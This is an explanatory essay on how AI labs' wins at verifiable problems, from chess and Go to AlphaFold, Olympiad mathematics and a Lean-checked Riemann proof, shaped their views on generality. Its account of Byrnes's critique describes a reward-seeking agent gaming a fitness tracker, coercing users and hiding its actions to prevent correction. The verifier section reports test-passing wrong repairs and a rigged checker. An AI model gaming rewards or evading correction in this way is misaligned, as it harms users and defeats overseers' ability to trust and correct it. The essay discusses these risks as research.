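# How wins on verifiable problems shaped AI labs' beliefs about generality

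## Verifiable problems and three meanings of generality

Artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories became known mainly for their results on problems with a clear score. Their programs beat the best human players at chess and Go, predicted the shapes of proteins and earned medal scores in mathematics competitions. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Several laboratories, above all Google DeepMind (DeepMind until 2023) and OpenAI, treated such wins as evidence about intelligence in general and based their research strategy on that view. Sceptics replied that a win at a scored problem shows only mastery of that problem. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what allows a machine to mark an answer and which meaning of "general" a speaker intends.

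### What makes a problem verifiable

A verifier is a procedure that determines reliably and with little effort whether an answer is right. The rules of a game, a set of software tests, or a program that checks proofs can serve as a verifier. A problem is verifiable if a verifier exists for it. Open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction, is work whose quality requires human judgment to assess or becomes clear only after a long time.

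Verifiability comes in degrees. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, written when he was a researcher at OpenAI, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates with the solution's real quality, and the score ranks better solutions above worse ones. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* describes a verifiable task as one that a system can practise, meaning it can start afresh, make a great many attempts and get an automatic reward for each.

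A finished game of Go meets almost all of these conditions. A short program can count the territory in a fraction of a second, without mistakes and at almost no cost, so a system can play millions of games. But the final score doesn't show which of the two hundred or so moves won the game.

The structure of a protein is a fact of nature, so a prediction of it has a definite error. A laboratory may need months to measure one structure, but a computer can then compare the measurement with any number of predictions in seconds. Wei describes doing this kind of work in advance as a way of improving verifiability, since an answer key turns a slow check into a quick one. There is no key for a protein that nobody has measured. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, uses a chemical example to separate "easy to verify" from "has a definite answer". Whether a certain reaction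 pathway yields a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes real experiments. A poem written to fixed constraints has no single right version, yet anyone can quickly check whether it meets them.

A contest problem in mathematics already has an answer key, so a program can check a model's final answer by comparing the two, but even this comparison can go wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In mathematics, rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones because they can treat equivalent answers, such as "1/2" and "0.5", as different. In one audit, four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer but written differently. Software tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong solutions.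 On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed all the tests.

Formal proof offers the most reliable check outside games. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are so many steps. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for such proofs, and was too long for any referee to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it one day after its release. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed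 that it proved the intended statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files also found no errors.

That reliability depends on Lean's kernel, a small program that must approve every proof. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in it. Joachim Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes two responses: a large collection of independent checkers, on the theory that they will not all share a bug, and then a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the problem in question. Experts had done this beforehand for the Riemann hypothesis, but that is not always the case. Xena's *…and the proof is checked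 in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. Nobody had yet run these tests systematically on the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with such code.

A policy memo is hard to verify by nearly every criterion. Two ministers may disagree about what makes a good one. A careful reader needs hours to assess it, and Wei points out that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. The policy's effects appear years later and are hard to separate from those of other events, and no government can go back and test a different memo. A judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, can mark the memo in seconds. This makes grading fast and cheap again, but its reliability remains in doubt. Gupta and Joshi cite judge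 models that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

### One training step in numbers

Laboratories care about verifiers because they allow training by trial and error at huge scale. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries things, receives a score called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the system is a language model and a verifier supplies the reward. RLVR usually starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, or from a base model that has since had some further training.

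A widely used form of RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares a model's answers to one problem with each other. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a contest problem, the number DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The verifier finds 4 right and 12 wrong. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ from one another, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Every answer then gets a training weight:

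$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

This comes to (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, for a right answer and (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58, for a wrong one. The trainer adjusts the model to make each piece of text in a right answer more probable, in proportion to 1.73, and each piece of a wrong answer less probable, in proportion to 0.58. GRPO also limits how far the model can move in one step. The weights sum to zero over the whole group. Right answers get more weight when they are rarer. If only one answer in 16 had been right, its weight would have been +3.87. The method assigns credit crudely, because when a right answer goes off track for a page before recovering, that page gets the same +1.73 as the rest.

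DeepSeek repeated this with 32 problems at a time for 10,400 steps, producing about 5.3 million marked answers. A person marking one answer a minute, day and night, would need ten years. During that run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens when all 16 are right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of the update from one problem scales with the standard deviation of its rewards, which is largest when the answers split evenly between right and wrong and zero when they agree. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 contains no right answer in about 85% of cases.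 Across a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups at a group size of eight. The training system *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and samples more problems until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers.

A model that never produces a right answer to a problem gives the trainer nothing to reinforce, however many groups of answers it samples. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude from this that RLVR can sharpen ways of reasoning the model already has but cannot reliably take it beyond them. But their mathematical model covers only one problem in isolation. Training on easier problems might raise the chance of solving a harder one above zero, and the model could then start learning from the harder problem too.

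The damage from a faulty verifier depends on the fault. If the verifier passes or fails each answer at random with equal probability, then in the earlier group it passes, on average, 2 of the 4 right answers and 6 of the 12 wrong ones. The mean score and standard deviation are then both 0.5, so passed answers get a weight of +1 and failed answers get −1. These weights cancel among the right answers and among the wrong ones, and the model moves in no useful direction. If the verifier instead fails every right answer and passes every wrong one, the right answers get −1.73, the wrong ones get +0.58, and training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues reduce this to one number, the share of right answers the verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. In their model of training, the system learns if the number is positive, drifts if it is zero and unlearns if it is negative.

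A verifier can be quite bad and still useful, provided its mistakes are random. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Mistakes that the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In another experiment from the same survey, Egashira and colleagues rigged a checker to reward wrong answers containing the word "python". The model kept receiving rewards, but its accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

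### Three claims behind the word "general"

When people call an AI result general, they may be referring to a method, a system or transfer. A general method is a training recipe that works on many problems and produces a separate system for each. A general system is a single trained system that performs many different tasks. Transfer occurs when training on some tasks improves a system's performance on others it did not train on.

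A method can be general even if the systems it produces are not. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by the same method, self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. But each game needed its own training run and produced its own network, so the network for Go could not play chess. Wei discusses AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions to one stated problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. It fits itself to that single problem, which is not a weakness if the problem is open and valuable.

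A system can be general without much transfer. DeepSeek-R1 does mathematics, writes code and answers everyday requests, and DeepSeek published the model's scores at several stages of training. During one stage of RL aimed at reasoning, its AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. Over the same stage, its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares replies to ordinary requests, rose from 50.1 to 55.8, and its score on ArenaHard, a similar benchmark, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The large gains on these two benchmarks, to 87.6 and 92.3 respectively, came after DeepSeek had also trained the model on general writing and rewarded it for the kind of replies people prefer. With one model and two benchmarks with fallible judges, this is weak evidence of how much transfer RLVR produces in general, but it does show that a system can be good at two things because its makers trained it on both.

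The distinction affects what we can conclude from a win. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. This is a prediction about method, and it could come true without any transfer between tasks if laboratories built a verifier for each new one. Where no verifier exists, Karpathy thinks progress must come from weaker means such as imitation, or from generalization with "fingers crossed". Toner asks where else machines can grade answers to hard problems in the next few years, and how far training on those problems will improve other work. She finds that people in machine learning tend to expect a good deal from both, while less technical people are far more sceptical. A win at Go or in a mathematics contest is direct evidence on her first question, but it is evidence on the second only if somebody also tests the system on something else.

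### The main wins, 1997 to 2026

*Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* (Ganesh Mani, 2021) recounts the victories of 1997, 2011 and 2016. The Lean project's timeline includes the 2024 Olympiad medal, and *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, from the investment firm Wing, gives the 2025 scores.

| Year | Scoring rule | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Result of a chess match | IBM's Deep Blue, against world champion Garry Kasparov |
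| 2011 | Money won on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | IBM's Watson, against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter |
| 2016 | Result of a five-game Go match | DeepMind's AlphaGo, 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| 2019 | Result of a match at the team video game Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, 2–0 against the world champions, OG |
| 2020 | Closeness of predicted protein structures to laboratory measurements | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, first in the CASP contest |
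| 2024 | Points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, out of 42 | Google DeepMind, at silver-medal level |
| 2025 | Points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, out of 42 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at gold-medal level with 35 each |
| 2026 | Acceptance by Lean of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with the company's model Claude |

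## Google DeepMind's view: methods proved on games carry over to science

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and still leads it. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, a lecture at Cambridge, Hassabis (2025) recalled that the founders described their mission in two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He always treated games as a means to the first step. They came with a score and ranged from easy to extremely hard, and a computer could play them far faster than any person.

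Hassabis (2024) stated this view most strongly in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*. He had just shared the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and he described AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo as two uses of the same method. Both look for the best solution among too many to try one by one. The system first learns a model of the possibilities from data or a simulator, then uses the model to guide a search towards the solutions that score best on an objective. Hassabis called this "a very general solution". He argued that the same method can search chemical compounds instead of Go positions and find a molecule that binds to its target in the body and to little else.

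He gave three criteria for a suitable problem: a huge space of possible combinations, a clear objective to optimize, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, an unambiguous winner and rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. A typical protein could fold into roughly 10^300 shapes, and biologists had spent decades collecting measured structures. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview by a Google executive, adds importance as a criterion. DeepMind prefers "root node" problems, whose solution opens up new branches of research.

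The second criterion comes close to requiring a verifier. Taken strictly, Hassabis's claim is about a general method for problems whose solutions can be scored, and it doesn't imply that a system trained on Go will be good at anything else. He has also conjectured that ordinary computers running learning algorithms can efficiently model any pattern found in nature, which is a much broader claim.

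### From Atari to MuZero

DeepMind gave its successive early systems less and less knowledge of the games they played. Around 2013 it built DQN, a neural network that received the pixels of an Atari video game and had to maximize the score without being told what the objects on the screen were. IBM's Deep Blue, by contrast, had relied on chess knowledge that programmers wrote by hand. Hassabis argues that such programs never scaled to general intelligence because they could not deal with the unexpected.

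In 2015 DeepMind reported DQN's results on 49 Atari games and called it the first artificial agent able to learn to excel at a diverse range of challenging tasks. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each one. DQN reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on more than half of the games. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, because a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, and random attempts almost never got that far.

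For Go, DeepMind returned to using human knowledge. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, nobody had written successful rules of thumb for the game, so AlphaGo learned from databases of human games. It then improved by self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the professional commentators and helped decide the game about a hundred moves later. Hassabis saw in that move the potential for such systems to discover new knowledge, and he hoped to extend this to all of science. In his Nobel slides, he attributes AlphaGo's mastery to self-play and leaves out the human games.

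AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games. Hassabis describes the training as a loop. A network given only the rules plays perhaps 100,000 games against itself, more or less at random. A second network learns from those games to predict which moves the players will choose and who will win. If the second network beats the first in at least 55% of their games, it replaces the first and generates the next batch of games. After 17 or 18 rounds, which take a day or less, the program plays above world-champion level. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

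A few weeks later DeepMind removed most of what was specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when someone rotates or reflects the board, which isn't true of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped this trick and used nearly identical settings for chess, shogi and Go. They called the result AlphaZero. Its network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, *v*. A search then plays out promising continuations and produces improved move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training changes the network's parameters θ to reduce

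$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the forecast for similar positions. The second term moves the network's initial move probabilities towards those produced by the search, so a move that the network gave 10% and the search gave 60% becomes more likely next time. The last term keeps the parameters small. The system produces all these quantities itself except *z*, which comes from the verifier and ties training to real success at the game.

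Silver and his co-authors tested AlphaZero in matches of 100 games, with a minute of thinking time per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, a champion chess program | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, a champion shogi program | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but that training used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips just to generate games.

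Silver and colleagues concluded that a general-purpose algorithm could reach superhuman performance "across many challenging domains". They had shown this in three two-player board games, each with no hidden information and a perfect simulator. This is good evidence for a general method within that family of problems. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong.

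AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows that the designers sometimes needed human knowledge. StarCraft players see only part of the map and choose among an enormous number of actions. AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games, then improved by playing against a league of its own variants. It reached Grandmaster, the top rank on the game's online ladder.

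MuZero, also from 2019, plans without using the game's rules. AlphaZero's search needs to know what position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns this for itself. One part of the network turns the board or screen into an internal state. A second predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward for an imagined action. A third predicts good moves and the eventual result. The internal state doesn't have to look like a real board, as long as the predictions are accurate.

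MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier system. It beat that system on 42 of the games. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that MuZero might open the way to real-world domains "for which there exists no perfect simulator", such as robotics and industrial control.

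MuZero planned without a simulator, but it still had to learn by playing the actual games. The main Atari result took 20 billion frames of play per game, or more than ten years at normal speed. In Go, longer searches kept improving MuZero's play even at a hundred times the search time used in training. On Atari the benefit was smaller and levelled off at around 100 imagined continuations, perhaps, Schrittwieser and colleagues thought, because the learned model was less accurate there. Such errors would matter more in a messier setting, such as a factory, than in a video game.

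### AlphaFold and the CASP contest

Hassabis had been interested in protein folding since he was a student in the 1990s. DeepMind started the AlphaFold project in 2016, "pretty much the day after" the team returned from the match against Lee. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape within milliseconds, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold's task is to predict the shape from the sequence. Biologists told Hassabis that measuring a single structure could take a doctoral student four or five years.

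Part of the attraction was CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest that the biologist John Moult and others have run every two years since 1994. The organizers obtain about 100 newly measured, unpublished protein structures. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences and submit predictions, which the organizers compare with the measurements. Since no team can have seen the answers, memorizing known proteins isn't enough. CASP therefore gave a slow experimental science a quick, reliable score like the ones games have.

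The main score is the Global Distance Test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts what percentage of the amino acids fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

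A prediction with 50% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 77.5. Because the looser thresholds also count, a team can see its predictions improving long before they are good enough to use, whereas a Go program gets no partial credit for a lost game.

The winning scores had hardly improved for about a decade, staying at around 60 by Hassabis's account. Experimentalists had told DeepMind that predictions would need to score around 90 to compete with laboratory measurements. AlphaFold first entered in 2018 and won. Hassabis says its result was almost 50% better than the next best system's, but it still fell short of that accuracy. DeepMind then redesigned the system from scratch. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median GDT of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category, and the organizers declared the problem solved.

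CASP scored predictions of a protein's static shape. Hassabis describes AlphaFold 2's output as a snapshot and says that biology also requires an understanding of how proteins move and interact, which later versions began to address. Even so, AlphaFold 2 had large practical value, which no game victory had matched. DeepMind predicted structures for about 200 million known proteins within a year and published them for free, and more than two million researchers have used AlphaFold.

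### What AlphaFold 2 took from the games

AlphaFold owed something to the game work. Hassabis says that after the AlphaGo match in Seoul, the company felt its techniques were mature enough for real problems. David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar, both co-wrote the 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2. As in the game projects, a well-funded team picked a famous problem with a public score and kept rebuilding its system until it won.

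The technical inheritance is much thinner, as a comparison with AlphaZero makes plain:

| | AlphaZero | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of training data | Games against itself | About 170,000 structures measured by biologists |
| What training corrects | Wrong forecasts of moves and results | Differences from the measured structure |
| Knowledge built in by the designers | Rules of the game | Evolutionary and physical constraints on proteins |
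| How it reaches an answer | Search through possible moves | Repeated refinement of one predicted structure |

AlphaFold 2 learned from known protein structures, not from self-play or trial and error for a reward. Its designers added specialist knowledge at a time when the game researchers were proud of removing it. DeepMind also trained it on its own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures had not been measured. This is a little like self-play, except that there were no measurements to correct the predictions in the way that the result of a Go game can correct a player.

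Hassabis's shared recipe, a learned model that guides a search towards an objective, fits AlphaFold only loosely. It best fits the 2018 version, in which a network predicted the distances between parts of a protein and a separate procedure then adjusted the structure to match them. In 2020 DeepMind replaced both steps with a single network that produced the structure directly. This version, AlphaFold 2, reached atomic accuracy but was further from the recipe. In the 2026 interview Hassabis suggests that a natural system's objective might be to minimize its energy, but DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to reproduce measured structures.

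AlphaFold is therefore weak evidence that methods proved on games carry over to science, though it is better evidence that a laboratory can carry over its skill in choosing and attacking scored problems. Two other DeepMind projects from 2022, both of which Hassabis listed in his Nobel lecture, support the claim about methods. AlphaTensor adapted AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying matrices by turning the search into a single-player game. Another team used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a controller for the superheated plasma in a fusion reactor, and the controller then worked on a real machine. The methods carried over because each problem had a simulator or an exact check.

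### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argued that training on a single score could produce general intelligence, though none of the above shows that it can. Its hypothesis is that we can understand all the abilities we associate with intelligence, from perception to language and social skill, as serving one goal, maximizing reward.

Silver and colleagues argue that pursuing a single goal in a complex environment requires many abilities. To keep itself fed, a squirrel must recognize good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. None of these abilities needs a separate goal, because the squirrel needs them all to avoid hunger. On this view, the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might eventually need to understand tides, persuade people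 to help and build a company. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a powerful enough agent that learns by trial and error in a rich enough environment will acquire general intelligence in practice.

The article's main example is AlphaZero. Go researchers had once studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of these skills together from a reward given only at the end of each game. This shows that a simple score can produce varied and well-integrated skills, though all of them are skills at Go. The inference to general intelligence depends on the richer environment, and the article supports that step with an argument but no experiment. The four authors, all at DeepMind, acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the natural world, and they give no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn. Herbert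 Roitblat, replying in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), complained that they supported the thesis by repeating it.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave a more detailed reply in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that maximizing a single number could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but object that Go is unusual in having one clear objective, while most decisions outside games involve several that conflict. Designers usually combine objectives into a weighted sum, but an agent that maximizes a weighted sum can never choose certain compromises. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme plans always scores at least 5 and the balanced plan scores 4, so the agent never picks the balanced plan.

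A designer could avoid the problem in this example by scoring each plan on its weaker side, which gives 0, 0 and 4, but would have to know the right trade-off before training begins. Vamplew and colleagues make a related point about transfer that is harder to answer. They argue that an agent trained on only one reward has no basis for adapting when the goal changes, whereas an agent that tracks several objectives separately can learn about all of them and switch. AlphaZero fits their account, since DeepMind had to train it afresh for every game. Silver and his co-authors would reply that an agent in a rich enough world meets so many different situations that it must learn to adapt to earn its one reward. Results from board games can't settle this disagreement, because the games don't contain such variety.

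### "The Era of Experience"

Four years later, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, two of the same authors, Silver and Sutton (2025), listed the successes of reinforcement learning in Go, chess, poker, StarCraft and other simulated tasks. But they conceded that agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. Language models trained on human writing provided the missing breadth, but in exchange the field gave up a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself.

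Silver and Sutton want to combine the two. They argue that high-quality human data is running out, and that a system trained on human judgments cannot find ideas its judges fail to appreciate. They propose that agents instead learn over months or years from the consequences of their own actions. As an early sign, they cite Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more with a proof checker.

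The proposal depends on what they call grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the world instead of from an expert's opinion of a plan. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a climate scientist from measurements of carbon dioxide. The user would state a goal in words, a neural network would select and combine the relevant signals into a reward, and the network would adjust over time based on how satisfied the user was. If this worked, much open-ended work could be scored. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly one billion dollars, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

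Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably resemble MuZero more than today's language models, but he denies that anyone knows how to give them the right goals. If an agent's reward for improving someone's fitness depends on the steps a wearable tracker records, the agent can earn more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise without end.

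Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such failures and adjust the reward, as managers do when employees game a target. Byrnes accepts that this works for current systems, but argues that an agent that plans well enough will foresee the correction and act to prevent it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. He disputes the assumption that a measured signal can stand in for what people want, not the prediction about capability. Raising the score in Go can do no harm because the score is the goal, but step counts and exam results are only related to the goal, and that relation may weaken once a powerful system tries to raise them.

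A signal can also be too slow or too ambiguous to train on. Global carbon dioxide levels change over years and depend on billions of people's actions, so they are very little help in judging one agent's suggestion. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training agents from their use by real people, describes the same obstacle in ordinary digital work, where the agent gathers plenty of experience but there is no automatic way to tell whether its action did what the user actually wanted.

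### AlphaEvolve and the problem of asking good questions

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's flagship discovery system of 2025, still needed a way to score its results automatically. It uses language models to propose changes to a computer program. An evaluator, also a program, runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. In one task, the system sought a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible. A procedure from 1969, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48, and a computer could check that it was correct. AlphaEvolve was far easier to apply to new problems than AlphaZero had been, because its language models could already write code, but a person still had to choose the problem and write the evaluator.

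Hassabis thinks the part still left to humans is the harder one. In the 2026 interview, he and Manyika discuss what AI still lacks for science, and he says that "asking the right question is the hardest part". He considers it much harder to come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis than to solve a difficult problem.

Hassabis proposes a test of this more difficult ability. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available by 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They could check the result only because Einstein has already done the work. For new conjectures, Hassabis relies on human judgment and wants to see several that mathematicians agree are meaningful. He also asks whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go, rather than find a great new strategy within it, as AlphaGo did.

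## OpenAI's view: scale that wins a hard scored task will win elsewhere

In an early statement of its technical goals, OpenAI (2016) planned to train a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games, with a household robot and an agent that understands language as separate projects. A year later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk, another co-founder, that work on learning new games quickly was "not where we want to be", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a lawsuit with Musk. In the same update, he reported that a program for one game, Dota 2, grew stronger when the team gave it more computers. OpenAI concluded from that program that the algorithms it already had would go much further than researchers expected if it ran them on far more hardware.

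### Choosing Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, explained why OpenAI chose the game in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). He said the team wanted a hard game because a game is "very binary testable", so they would know for certain when they had succeeded. They went down a list of the most popular games on the streaming site Twitch. League of Legends came first, but it didn't run on Linux and had no interface through which a program could play. Dota 2 was the first game on the list with everything the team needed.

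In public, OpenAI gave a more ambitious reason for working on Dota 2. OpenAI (2018) argued that games like it start to capture the messiness of the real world, and hoped that systems able to solve them would be "highly general, with applications outside of games". A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes and requires some 20,000 decisions from a program that acts on every fourth frame, whereas a game of Go takes about 150 moves. Dota 2 players also see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. OpenAI promised to judge the project ultimately by its use on real-world tasks, which is a much stricter test than beating the champions.

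### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five, the program for the full team game, learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017. The network chooses actions and also forecasts how much reward will follow. If an action turns out better than the forecast, its advantage *A* is positive and training makes the action more likely. If it turns out worse, *A* is negative and training makes it less likely. PPO limits each change by maximizing

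$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" limits *r* to the stated range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the network gave a successful action a 10% chance. Raising the chance to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further doesn't, so one lucky game can't change the network too much. DeepSeek's GRPO keeps this limit but drops the forecast.

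The network started from random settings and learned by self-play, playing 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. Its heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games, but after several days they were using basic human strategies. Sutskever thought self-play could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because an agent whose opponents are always about as good as itself must keep getting smarter to win.

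*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run that lasted ten months and processed batches of about two million frames every two seconds. At its peak, the run used 1,536 graphics processors, each handling 120 sequences of 16 time steps, for a total of 2.9 million time steps per batch. Compared with AlphaGo, the batches were 50 to 150 times larger, the network 20 times larger and the training 25 times longer. The program played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota.

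The main surprise was that PPO could handle long-term planning. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had believed that a game this long would need new algorithms, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a task into smaller goals. PPO has no such mechanism. It weights a reward *t* steps in the future by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1. OpenAI raised γ during training to 0.9997, so a reward five minutes (2,250 steps) away counted about half as much as an immediate one (0.9997^2250 ≈ 0.51). In the original PPO experiments, a reward lost half its weight after half a second. When Berner and colleagues later continued training with longer horizons, of 6 to 12 minutes, the program won more often. Irpan (2018), a machine learning blogger, was also surprised that plain PPO was good enough and that it worked over such long stretches of play.

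The program had human help. Its reward counted kills, deaths, money and other measures that players use to follow a game, because rewarding victory alone worked poorly. In a test on the one-against-one version, a program whose reward depended only on winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving at a semi-professional level. The programmers also wrote fixed rules for the order in which heroes bought items. The program read the state of the game as a list of about 16,000 numbers, because drawing the screen for every training game would have taken too much computing power.

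### What the victories showed

In August 2017 an early version beat top professionals one against one, but it had obvious gaps. One professional, Pajkatt, won a game with an early item purchase that had never come up in the program's training. The team then added that purchase to the training games. After the event the team let a crowd play the program on about 50 computers, and people found many ways to exploit it. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, had expected this because the program could only learn from situations that came up in its own games.

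The five-player program lost to professionals in 2018. On 13 April 2019, after training with eight times as much computation, it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms, but found that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

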